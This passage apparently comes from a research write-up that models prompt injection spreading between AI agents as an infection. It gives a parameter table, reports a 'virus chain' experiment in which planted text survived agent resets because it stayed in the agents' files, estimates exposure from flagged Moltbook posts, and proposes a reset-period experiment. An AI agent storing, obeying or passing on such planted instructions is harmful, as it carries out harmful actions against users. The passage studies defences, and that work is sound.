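| Outside infection rate ε | How often an agent stores a planted instruction it reads, from 3% to 93% in the tests by Xu and colleagues | How often working agents come across planted instructions |
| Cost of a reset C | Restart times, and the effect of emptying an agent's notes | The total loss from one ordinary reset, in hours of work |
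| Harm per infected hour h | Whether agents carried out particular harmful actions | What those actions would cost a real user |

In the virus chain, infected agents sometimes failed to pass the text on after a wipe. The recorded rate of these failures isn't a clearance probability, because the text was still in the agents' files and they might pass it on at the next meeting. The failures lower β but don't shorten the infection.

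The closest evidence for ε is the search of Moltbook, which flagged about 2,000 of 700,000 posts. An agent that read 20 random posts an hour would come across a flagged post about every 17 hours. Hardly any of the attempts seem to have spread, so the actual infection rate would be much lower. The estimate doesn't cover email or ordinary web pages.

These experiments also don't compare different reset periods. A direct test of the formulas would let groups of agents do ordinary work for several days, with one agent in each group infected at the start, and record every message between them. Some groups would reset every hour, others every four hours or once a day, and half the groups at each period would also get their original files back. The messages would give the number of contacts and the chance of infection per contact, and the share of agents still infected after each reset would give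 c. If infections persisted at periods where they should die out according to the model, the most likely reason would be a carrier that the resets had missed.
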